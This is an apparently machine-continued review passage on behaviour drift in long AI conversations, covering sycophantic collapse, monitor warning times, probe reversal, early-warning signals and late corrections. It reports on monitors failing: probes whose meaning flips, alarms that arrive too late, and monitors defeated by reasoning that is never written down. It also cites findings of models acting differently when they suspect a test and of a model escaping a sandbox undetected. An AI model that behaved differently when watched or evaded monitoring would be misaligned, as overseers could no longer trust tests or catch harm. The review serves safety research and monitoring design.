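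### Dating the change in each conversation

Recording the turn when each conversation changes avoids some of the problems with averages. In *SPINE*, Tang and colleagues did this for conversations of up to 25 turns, using 100 questions with a false premise and 100 based on a stereotype. A judge rated each reply from 4 down to 0 for how firmly it held the correct position. A score of 0, which they call collapse, meant the model had asserted the false claim as generally true, and the conversation ended there.

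The table is calculated from their results for false premises. Each figure is the share of conversations that collapsed in the next group of turns, out of those that had not yet collapsed. The table leaves out questions the model got wrong from the start.

| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
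| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |

After turn 10, the risk mostly fell, although few Gemini conversations remained by then. If pressure accumulated toward a crossover point that was similar for every question, the risk would rise with time. The questions on which a model is easiest to persuade drop out first, so later turns contain a larger share of those on which it was always hard to persuade. The fall therefore doesn't show that models become more stable as they resist.

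The ratings within conversations are also evidence against a steady slide. A fall in the rating didn't reliably predict a later collapse, and models sometimes recovered the correct position after weakening. In one conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek still held its position at full strength at turn 9 but collapsed at turn 12, where its reasoning described the agreement as a lie. The answer can therefore change before the reasoning does. Among the models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the collapses examined, depending on the model and type of question.

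A five-level rating is coarse, and the final step requires an outright assertion, so a model whose p rose smoothly could still appear to collapse in a single turn. *FIGS* (2026) raises a related problem with an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench, which records when a model first switches sides but misses accommodation that builds up without a switch. Sampling many replies at each turn would show whether p itself had jumped.

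In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) recorded when models gave in to temptation across 84,540 runs. At each of 20 steps, a model could take one marshmallow or keep waiting for two. The risk of taking it was about 6% at the first step, roughly nine times the average of about 0.7% at each later step. The risk was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaked both early and late for Llama-3.1-8B. An early peak suggests that the instructions determined the choice, since hardly any context had accumulated by then. Telling the model to act as a child, for example, multiplied the odds of giving in at any step by almost nine.

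If conversations have a constant risk of switching behavior at each turn, the average across them changes smoothly even if every switch is abrupt. With a 5% risk per turn, 40% of conversations would have switched after 10 turns and 64% after 20. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why models lose accuracy on medical questions when a user suggests a wrong answer at each turn. Most of the 17 models tested did worse in this setting than when they saw all the options at once.

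Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, looked for the causes of a first wrong answer over eight rounds of pressure on nine models. A large change in meaning from one user message to the next went with a much higher risk of failure, almost five times as high for GPT-4o. They also found that the total change over the conversation was protective, and suggest that models adapt to gradual change. This second result is doubtful because longer conversations have more time to accumulate change, which could create the association by itself, and because the paper also reports that the conversations with the most accumulated change failed soonest.

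### Conditions that go with each shape

Length alone doesn't determine how fast a model drifts. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models had to follow a user's requirements over 50 turns. Their accuracy fell as requirements accumulated, but returned to its initial level when new requirements replaced the old ones. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models on 100-turn dialogues. With the full dialogue in context, they got about 60% of answers right over the first five turns but only about 10% after turn 20. Their accuracy stayed high when they read a verified summary of the current state instead. The summary removed the models' earlier mistakes from the context but also gave them correct information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of those mistakes.

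Behavior tends to drift slowly when many messages push it weakly in the same direction, as in the therapy-like conversations and the long political texts. The drift levels off when the messages stop changing, when ordinary tasks or reminders counteract it, or when the behavior is near its limit. Behavior changes suddenly when a single message is strong evidence, such as an instruction to play a criminal, or when the model is nearly undecided and has to take a side.

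Some sharp drops come from the rules of the test. *One Battle After Another* (2025) reports that models fail most often at turns 4–5 and 11–12 of conversations with up to 50 turns, and attributes this to a shared limit on how much complexity they can handle. But its simulated users run out of patience after repeated failures, and the drop at turns 4–5 comes just after many of them do.

Studies of these different conditions also tend to use different measurements. Most of the evidence for slow drift comes from activations or averages, while most of the evidence for sudden change comes from recording whether a behavior occurred. An experimenter could test how much of the difference is real by recording both the activations and the probability of the behavior at every turn of the same conversations. Repeating the same user messages with the model's earlier replies replaced by neutral ones would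 then show how much of the shift came from feedback.

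## How much warning a monitor gets

A monitor is a person or program that watches a model's outputs or internal activations and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. Its warning time is the amount of context between its first reliable signal and the crossover point. Warning time depends on the shape of the curve, what the monitor measures, and how often it checks.

### Checks every ten examples

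Suppose a monitor checks a model after every ten examples and can detect a behavior once its probability reaches 5%. The table applies this to the three worked cases of the S-curve formula.

| Prior b | Discount α | p = 5% at | Crossover N* | Longest possible warning | Checks between 5% and the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| −6 | 0.5 | 9 | 36 | 27 | 3 |
| −20 | 0.5 | 289 | 400 | 111 | 11 |

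How much warning a monitor gets depends on how many examples the rise spans compared with the gap between checks. In the first case, the behavior goes from 5% at 3 examples to 95% at 9. This all happens between the checks at 0 and 10, so the first signal comes after the change is over. In the second case, the transition runs from 9 to 81 examples, and eight checks fall inside it, three of them before the crossover. The third case gives the most warning, even though it has the longest quiet period and the most abrupt rise relative to that period.

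Detecting a behavior that appears in 5% of answers takes more than one sample. If the monitor samples 20 answers at each check in the second case, it has a 68% chance of catching the behavior at 10 examples, where p is 5.5%. But a single sighting isn't reliable, because the behavior starts at 0.25% and would also turn up in about 5% of checks on an empty context. Requiring two sightings cuts these false alarms to about 0.1% of checks, but lowers the chance of an alarm at 10 examples to 30%. The chance rises to 89% at 20 examples, but that leaves 16 examples of warning instead of 27.

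The crossover is also a late deadline if a single bad answer does harm. Suppose that in the second case the model answers once after every example, and its answers don't influence each other. In half of such conversations, the model will have shown the behavior at least once by the 15th example, 21 examples before the crossover.

### Forecasting the crossover from log-odds

A monitor that can read probabilities doesn't have to wait for the behavior to appear. In the second case, the log-odds rise from −4 after four examples to −3 after nine. The probability rises from 1.8% to 4.7%, which few people would notice in the answers. If the monitor's designers know that α is 0.5, they can plot log-odds against the square root of N. The log-odds rise by one unit as the square root goes from 2 to 3, so they should reach zero when the square root is 6. After nine examples, the designers can therefore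 forecast the crossover at 36 examples, 27 examples ahead.

The forecast depends on the discount α, which the designers can't determine from two readings. If they assume that α is 0, a gain of one unit in five examples implies that the remaining three units will take 15 more, which puts the crossover at 24 examples. Assuming that α is 0.5 puts it at 36, which would be 12 examples too late if α were actually 0. It is therefore safer to act on the earlier forecast when α is unknown. A third reading at 16 examples would help, since the log-odds would be −2 if α is 0.5 and −1.6 if it is 0.

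Small errors in the readings can greatly change the estimated crossover. With α known to be 0.5, an error of 0.2 in each reading could put the crossover at 25 examples (readings of −4.2 and −2.8) or 69 (readings of −3.8 and −3.2). Averaging over many test questions would reduce the error.

The gap between two options can shrink in the same way inside a single reply. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a toy model that always writes the symbol with the highest score. Symbol A leads symbol B by 0.021 at one step and by 0.001 at the next, and then B leads by 0.012. The output is A, A, B, so a reader sees no change until the flip, while someone watching the scores would see A's lead shrink just one symbol earlier.

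### What a forecast needs

Monitoring first requires access to the model's probabilities, because someone who can only sample answers would need about 1,400 of them to estimate log-odds near −4 with a standard error of 0.2.

The monitor's designers must also specify the behavior in advance. Bigelow and colleagues could read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" because each questionnaire tested for one trait. But no single word identifies a reply that encourages a user to isolate themselves. A monitor could add a test question to a copy of the conversation and read the probabilities there, but it would still miss any behavior that nobody had written a question for.

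Finally, forecasting the change from earlier readings requires evidence to keep arriving at a steady rate. A single strong message, such as an instruction to play a criminal, can bring on the change at once, and earlier readings could not predict that message. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) derives a formula for the point at which a model's output turns harmful. In that formula, a prompt that already leans toward the harmful content moves the point to roughly zero.

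The same paper compares its formula with a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which sent 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and found harmful content in 53% of the responses. Repeating a prompt often gave mixed outcomes, which the paper cites as support for its prediction that prompts near the boundary tip at random. This support is weak, because any model that samples its answers would give mixed outcomes if its probability of producing harmful content were between 0 and 1. The mixed outcomes do show why a forecast can give the probability of a behavior at a given point but not the turn on which it will first appear.

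Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting transition points could become an essential safety tool, but they didn't try to forecast later behavior from earlier readings. Arora and colleagues made such forecasts only on small networks.

### Alarms that come after the failure

A monitor can detect nearly every failure and still give no warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) trained probes to predict when a model was about to get stuck in a loop. On two open models, Apertus and Llama, the probes raised an alarm before most loops began. On a third, Mistral, they detected 99% of the loops, but the first alarm typically came after the loop had started. The Mistral probes flagged about the same share of tokens just before a loop as they did earlier in the text, so their alarms did not clearly indicate that a loop was approaching.

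In a further test, probes on Llama and Mistral still raised an alarm on almost every failed response, but their early-warning rates were only 0.20 and 0.12. A monitor's detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how early it warns.

The paper also compares its probes with alarms that go off at random. This control is necessary because an alarm with a 2% chance of going off at each token has an 87% chance of going off at least once within 100 tokens, so it would come before most late failures without detecting anything. A loop is an unusually clear failure with a definite starting point. Early alarms are harder to score for gradual changes in a persona, which have no such point.

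### Probes that reverse during a conversation

Another weakness of probes is that the activations they read can change meaning as the context grows. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers and recorded the model's activations as it read each possible answer. They then trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones and summarized its performance as a margin, which is positive when the probe scores the factual answers higher and negative when it scores them lower.

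Such a probe can easily fail. In a first test, Lampinen and colleagues trained one on questions with no other context, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The margin was negative within three turns. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. These probes may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true or ethical one. For the later experiments, the team therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the new probe had to recognize factual answers whether or not the model was reversing them.

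The improved probe also failed. The team replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, a model explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin had turned negative for questions about its topic but stayed roughly the same for generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Gemma's own answers also changed.

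| Questions | Correct with no context | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, "correct" means denying that the model has experiences, which some people would dispute. The answers in the chakras conversation are less ambiguous, and the reversal there was complete.

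Lampinen and colleagues got similar results whether Gemma wrote its own replies in the conversation about consciousness or the replies came from a script. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Stories had much less effect. The readings hardly moved after a story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved only somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. The researchers conclude that the activations follow the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge may not have changed.

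One further turn partly reversed the shift. The user told the model that it had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to review the conversation for problems, and the model criticized the earlier claims. The margin for the chakras questions moved back toward factual answers but did not become reliably positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

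The problem seems to get worse with model size. Gemma 3 12B showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27B version, and the 4B version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of its context. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but with no context it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, so the team couldn't test it on the longer conversations. A method that finds directions without labelled answers was even less reliable, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance on generic questions.

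Steering had the same weakness. The team found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" when it had no other context. Steering along that direction still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but it made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. A successful test in one long conversation therefore doesn't guarantee success in another.

The study tested only a few conversations because each needed its own set of questions. Asking a question may also change the role the model is playing. The team recorded activations just after an answer appeared in the text, so the experiment can't show whether the activations caused the model's answers.

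### Why this failure is hard to notice

Suppose a company trains a factuality probe on short prompts and raises an alarm when the model's answer scores below zero. After a conversation like the one about chakras, a false answer scores above zero and raises no alarm, while a true answer scores below zero and raises one. An operator couldn't tell from the score that its meaning had changed. Routine checks with generic questions would still pass, because the scores on those questions hardly moved.

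To catch the reversal, the monitor would need to ask the model questions with known answers about the current topic in a copy of the conversation. That is feasible for a medical assistant but much harder for a general chatbot. The same caution applies to any direction that researchers measure in short exchanges, including the Assistant Axis.

A shrinking margin might give a monitor time to act before the crossover if the margin falls before the model's answers change. The monitor would gain no time if the margin and the answers change together, as they might when a model switches roles in an argument. An experimenter could test this by recording the margin and the probability of each answer at every turn.

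### Critical slowing down

Some systems show warning signs that can be detected without specifying the new behavior in advance. These systems behave like a ball in a bowl that is slowly becoming shallower. The ball rolls back after small knocks, but it takes longer to return as the bowl flattens. Its position therefore becomes more similar to its position a moment earlier, and repeated knocks carry it further from the center. Scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down. It increases autocorrelation (the correlation between successive measurements) and variance. Researchers have used both to look for approaching tipping points in ice sheets, ocean currents and ecosystems.

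The feedback rule for conversations has the same property. If a share k of each shift carries over to the next turn and random pushes keep arriving, the autocorrelation from one turn to the next is k, and the variance of the shift is 1/(1−k²) times the variance of the pushes. That factor is 1.3 when k is 0.5, 5.3 when k is 0.9 and 50 when k is 0.99. As k rises slowly toward 1, the conversation should therefore show wider and longer fluctuations before runaway growth begins.

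However, the signal can stay hidden until very late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) analyzes a system in which one quantity approaches a tipping point, another stays stable, and the available measurement mixes the two. In this model, the variance of the first quantity grows in inverse proportion to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. Suppose an alarm goes off when the measured variance has risen by half. If the measurement contains only the first quantity, the alarm goes off with 44% of the original distance left. If it also contains the stable quantity, and that quantity starts with ten times the variance of the first, the alarm goes off with only 2.4% left.

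Measurements of conversations are likely to have this problem. The words in a reply depend mostly on its topic and style, so a general measure of how replies vary would include much variation unrelated to the behavior of interest. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also show that in systems with inertia, the variance of the position grows near the tipping point while the variance of the speed stays constant. A monitor that tracked only the change from one reply to the next might therefore miss a signal visible in the replies' positions.

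The indicators also require random disturbances to be much faster than the system's recovery, and the recovery to be much faster than the approach to the tipping point. A 20-turn conversation is hardly long enough for this. Even with 20 independent measurements, the standard error of an autocorrelation is about 0.2, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, show that the indicators can also raise false alarms. They studied a system whose recovery rates never change, so it wasn't approaching a tipping point. As they varied how strongly disturbances build up before fading, the variance rose a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reached 0.9997.

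A system can also tip while its current state is still stable, if a large random disturbance pushes it out. In a simple case that Chekroun and Lucarini analyze, the recovery rate falls as the square root of the distance to the tipping point, while the barrier that holds the system in place falls as that distance to the power 1.5. At a quarter of the original distance, recovery is half as fast but the barrier is an eighth of its original height. The risk of escape can therefore become serious while recovery still looks fairly normal.

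### Whether an evidence-driven curve slows down

The S-curve formula has no equivalent of the bowl. The log-odds are a running total of evidence, with no resting value to return to after a disturbance, and the model doesn't become less stable as it nears the crossover. A shift that follows the formula should therefore show no true critical slowing down.

It could still trigger the usual indicators. If the log-odds vary by 0.2 around their trend, the probability varies by about one percentage point when it is near 5% and by five points when it is near 50%. The probability's variance would therefore rise roughly 28-fold on the way to the crossover. But this rise adds no information beyond the probability itself, which the monitor would have to know anyway. The autocorrelation would also be misleading, because successive values of a running total are close together however far away the crossover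 is.

High autocorrelation is common in ordinary conversations too. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) measured it for 66 properties of turns in 202 conversations with language models and found values from 0.057 to 0.928. At 0.928, 50 turns give about as much information about an average as two independent measurements. According to the paper, analyses that treat turns as independent overstate their findings, especially for running totals.

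Critical slowing down is more plausible when feedback keeps a conversation near a stable state and then gradually weakens. The debates that Ko and Geiping studied seem to settle into such states. They compared each model's average behavior over turns 1 to 3 with its average over turns 18 to 20. This comparison can reveal a shift, but not whether recovery slowed before it.

The most direct test of the indicators comes from conversations between people. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) examined discussions among Wikipedia editors, some of which ended in personal attacks. It measured how variance changed over the five turns before the attack, or before the end of a civil discussion. The variance of word choice separated the two groups best, but the difference was only 0.36 standard deviations. Given one random discussion of each kind, this measure would rank them correctly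 about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, variance fell in both groups. According to the paper, it peaks earlier and then collapses, so an alarm that waited for variance to rise over those five turns would often not have gone off.

*Human Values Matter* (2026) measures autocorrelation in simulated societies of language-model agents. It reports 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another, and interprets the lower value as being farther from a tipping point. These figures measure how a whole society recovers, so they are weak evidence about a single model's context.

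None of these tests follows one model's context up to a known crossover, though such an experiment would take few resources. An experimenter could insert the same contrary message at different points in a long conversation and measure how many turns the log-odds take to recover. Recovery should take longer near the crossover if feedback is holding the behavior in place and weakening, but not if evidence is simply adding up.

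### From tests to use

All these estimates of warning time assume that a curve measured in tests also holds in real use, which may be wrong if a model can tell tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. It reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

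According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in a pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A suspicion matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took an improper shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

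The drop from 34% to 7% is a shift of about 1.9 in log-odds. If recognizing a test lowered the prior by the same amount in the second worked case, the crossover would come at about 63 examples in the test but at 36 in use. A company that scheduled its first check at 24 examples, where the test curve would reach 5%, would find the behavior already at 25% in use. Other behaviors may respond differently to a suspected test, so these figures only show how large the error could be.

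Correcting for this would require knowing how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts contained internal signs that recognizing a test had influenced a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of that influence. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell whether the measured warning times are too long or too short.

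A second problem is that monitors that read a model's written reasoning give warning only if the model writes down what it will do before doing it. 凤凰网 reports that, without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that agents write much less reasoning when they know that a monitor is present. If a model can plan a harmful action without writing anything, the monitor gets no warning before the action.

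AISI also tested a monitor that saw only actions. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude episodes in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

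## Whether a late intervention still works

If a monitor raises an alarm only after the crossover, the operator needs to know whether the shift can still be reversed, how much correction that takes, and whether the amount grows with delay. A shift could be fully reversible at turn 10 and still take twice as much correction to reverse at turn 20.

A system shows hysteresis if returning it to its old state takes more than reversing the change that moved it. For example, a small push can send a ball over a ridge, but bringing it back means pushing it all the way up the far side.

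Deleting all the text that caused a shift, however late, restores a language model's old probabilities because its weights haven't changed. Hysteresis can appear only when that text stays in the context and someone adds a correction.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measures hysteresis as the area between a mood score's path down and its path back up. The area was zero for an agent without a stored mood and 21.2 for the agent whose mood was slowest to change. The designers built in that slowness, so the result illustrates the measure but isn't evidence of hysteresis in ordinary models.

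### What the additive account predicts

In the S-curve formula, a correction adds a term to the log-odds. The table uses the earlier case with a prior of −6 and total evidence equal to the square root of N. It shows the correction needed to bring the behavior back to about 5%, or log-odds of −3. The last two columns show the number of contrary examples needed for the same effect, under two assumptions about the discount.

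| Examples N | Probability before correction | Correction in log-odds | Contrary examples, all discounted equally | Contrary examples, later ones discounted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 50% | −3 | 15 | 45 |
| 64 | 88% | −5 | 35 | 105 |
| 100 | 98% | −7 | 62 | 189 |
| 144 | 99.8% | −9 | 98 | 297 |

The correction needed grows smoothly as the intervention comes later, and there is no point after which intervening stops working. The correction also doesn't jump at the crossover, growing only from 2.9 one example before it to 3.1 one example after.

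A correction of −5 reduces the behavior to 5% if applied after 64 examples, but only to 27% after 100 and 73% after 144. The success of a fixed-strength correction falls along its own S-curve as the delay grows. This could look to an operator like a point of no return, even though a stronger correction would still work.

Whether there is hysteresis depends on how the discount works. The behavior reached 5% after nine examples, so returning to 5% from 64 examples means undoing the effect of 55. If the discount applies equally to the whole context, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, 35 contrary examples are enough. If each example counts for less the later it arrives, reversal takes 105, which is hysteresis by the definition above. Fits to contexts in which every example supports the behavior can't distinguish these two cases. In the coin-flip experiments, recent flips outweighed older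 ones, which would make reversal take fewer contrary examples than in either column.

Feedback can create a point of no return. If the carry-over k is 1.2, a shift of 5 in log-odds grows by 1 each turn without any new push, so a correction of −1 per turn only holds it at 5. Once the shift reaches 10, holding it there takes a correction of −2 per turn. If k is below 1, the shift fades once the push stops.

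In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly a behavior in one answer predicts the same behavior in the next. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% after a non-refusal. On trivia questions, they answered wrongly 44% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If these differences of 57 and 12 points measured how much of a shift carries over from one answer to the next, less than a fifth of a shift toward refusal would remain after three more answers, and almost none of a shift toward error.

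The true carry-over may be even lower, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other. A run of clearly harmful requests would produce a run of refusals even if earlier turns had no effect. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions, but either carry-over or question similarity could explain that.

### Asking a model to ignore earlier pressure

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) directly tested whether a shift can be reversed. A simulated user pressed a model to accept a wrong answer, gently at first and then insistently, and then withdrew the pressure in one of several ways. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer with its probability in a fresh conversation. The tests covered seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions, for 14 combinations.

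| Remedy | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Request to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System message warning about the pressure | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Restatement of the facts replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Deletion of the conversation or of the pressure | 14 |

The first four remedies left the pressure in the context. They often helped, but a combination counted as restored only if it came very close to the fresh conversation on all five measures.

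Shnaidman calls the remaining effect hysteresis, but much of it could come from too weak a correction. For Qwen2.5-7B, a request to ignore the pressure lowered the average probability of the wrong answer from 93% to 11% on one set of questions and from 97% to 34% on the other. The drops in log-odds were similar, about 4.7 and 4.2, although log-odds calculated from averages are only approximate. For Mistral-7B, the drops were only 2.2 and 1.3. The request seems to have had a limited effect that varied in size by model, as expected under the additive account.

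The results of deleting only some of the messages also fit that account. In the five combinations with the largest remaining effects, the wrong answer stayed 46 percentage points more likely than in a fresh conversation. Removing the most insistent message reduced this gap to 41 points, and removing the moderate one as well reduced it to 28. The gentlest message alone therefore produced more than half of the effect, as expected if later messages counted for less.

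A strong enough correction worked even when nothing was deleted. When Shnaidman added evidence labelled as trusted, accuracy across all 14 combinations rose to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after a simple request to ignore the pressure. But that evidence came from the answer key, so an operator would need to know the right answer already to match this result.

### Scheduled and triggered reminders

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared correction on a fixed schedule with correction triggered by measured drift. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 played a student with ADHD talking to a friend. They wanted to prevent drift, the gradual loss of this assigned character. Every four turns, four models rated the student's recent behavior on an 18-item ADHD scale from 0 to 54.

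Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The scheduled version intervened after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. The triggered version could intervene after any rating from the second to the sixth if the score had moved at least 4.3 points from the first. Each correction was visible to the model for only one reply.

| Correction | Timing | Reduction in the rate of drift | Final score |
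|---|---|---|---|
| Full persona repeated | Scheduled | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona repeated | Triggered | 38% | 12.9 |
| Reminder to reflect the persona | Scheduled | 22% | 10.9 |
| Reminder to reflect the persona | Triggered | 27% | 10.6 |
| Instruction about specific behaviors | Triggered | 87% | 18.9 |

The percentages compare the rate of decline after the second rating with the rate without intervention. Leins and colleagues found no evidence that triggered timing was better overall, even though the triggered versions of the first two corrections typically intervened four or five times instead of three.

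This result provides little evidence about the value of acting early, because both versions had their first chance to intervene at the same point. Much of the decline had already happened by then. The fitted slopes imply that the average conversation without intervention lost about 8 of its 20 points between the first two ratings. That drop is well above the trigger threshold, so the trigger often fired at its first opportunity and kept firing.

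The content of the correction mattered more. For the behavior-specific instructions, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences about what the student should do differently. But Leins and colleagues used the same scale to guide the correction and to measure its success, so the model playing the student may have learned what the raters were looking for without portraying the student better. They also didn't test these instructions on a fixed schedule.

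The corrections wore off quickly. When the full persona was repeated on a schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals that included a correction and fell by an average of 5.2 across the others. Part of this difference comes from the steep initial decline, which happened before any correction. But it suggests that the model could still recover the character late in the conversation and that the pressure away from it continued throughout. Dongre and colleagues likewise saw a model follow its formatting rules again immediately after a reminder.

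The finding about timing may not apply to sudden shifts. When a score falls by about 2.4 points between ratings, acting one rating late does little harm, and the next scheduled reminder can make up for the delay. If a single message changed the persona completely, the same schedule would leave an average of 2.5 bad replies before the next correction. A trigger that checked after every second reply would leave an average of 1.5, provided it detected the change at its first check, but neither method would prevent the first bad reply.

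### A limit that is always on

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues tested a method that doesn't wait for an alarm. Activation capping sets a minimum for how assistant-like a model's activations can be. At each token, it changes the activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the minimum. If v has length 1, τ is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3 units along the axis to reach 10, but if the position is 12, it changes nothing.

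They chose τ so that a quarter of the positions in a large collection of ordinary and role-playing answers fell below it. This threshold was close to the average for the model's ordinary answers, so the cap probably adjusts many of those slightly too. The cap worked only when applied to several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that asked a model to play a harmful role and then made a harmful request. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. They picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. The prompts had succeeded 65 to 89% of the time on the uncapped models, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of 26 to 35%.

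They also replayed the four illustrative conversations with the cap on. Qwen still agreed to play the broker of illegal trading tips but offered legal alternatives or refused. In the conversation about machine consciousness, it no longer encouraged the user's delusions. In the conversations with distressed users, the models suggested contacting other people. The cap therefore helped with both an immediate shift and gradual ones.

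However, the cap was on from the first turn, so these replays test whether it can prevent a shift, not whether it can reverse one late in a conversation. Switching it on at turn 10 would leave the model's earlier harmful replies in the context, where they could still influence what it says. The replayed user messages were also written in response to the uncapped model, and a real user who got more careful answers might have written something different.

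An always-on limit doesn't require detecting a shift, but it still depends on measuring the right thing. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction had the opposite effect after a long conversation, so a cap along such a direction could make the behavior worse.

### How much text redirects a settled loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to redirect a model that keeps reading its own output. GPT-4o mini ran for 30 steps, and Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens at one step, or more in some runs. An algorithm clustered the texts by content and style, and Kaplanski compared each run's final cluster with that of an undisturbed run from the same prompt.

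In the main setting, each output was added to the end of the context. About 40 tokens of text written to fit the conversation were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners. But two undisturbed runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so chance accounts for most of that effect. The largest increase over chance was 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens.

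Whether a run stayed out of its original cluster after an insertion depended on how much of the context the loop kept. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, the inserted text dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, and only 36% of runs given a 400-token insertion left their original cluster and were outside it at the end. When the loop kept everything, that share reached 50% at about 400 tokens and 75 to 80% at 1,500. Fewer runs ended in the same new cluster they had entered right after the insertion. About 16% did so with the 12,000-character limit, and with the full history it took about 1,500 tokens to reach 50%.

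In other loops, each output replaced the whole context. Nearly all of these runs changed cluster after an insertion, but mostly because the inserted text became the next context. When the model could see the insertion for one step but its own output became the next context, only 12 to 32% of runs ended in a different cluster. In a simulated dialogue between a curious user and a helpful agent, 62% of runs ended in a different cluster after five tokens of neutral text were inserted. That figure includes chance differences and doesn't show whether the inserted text had a lasting effect.

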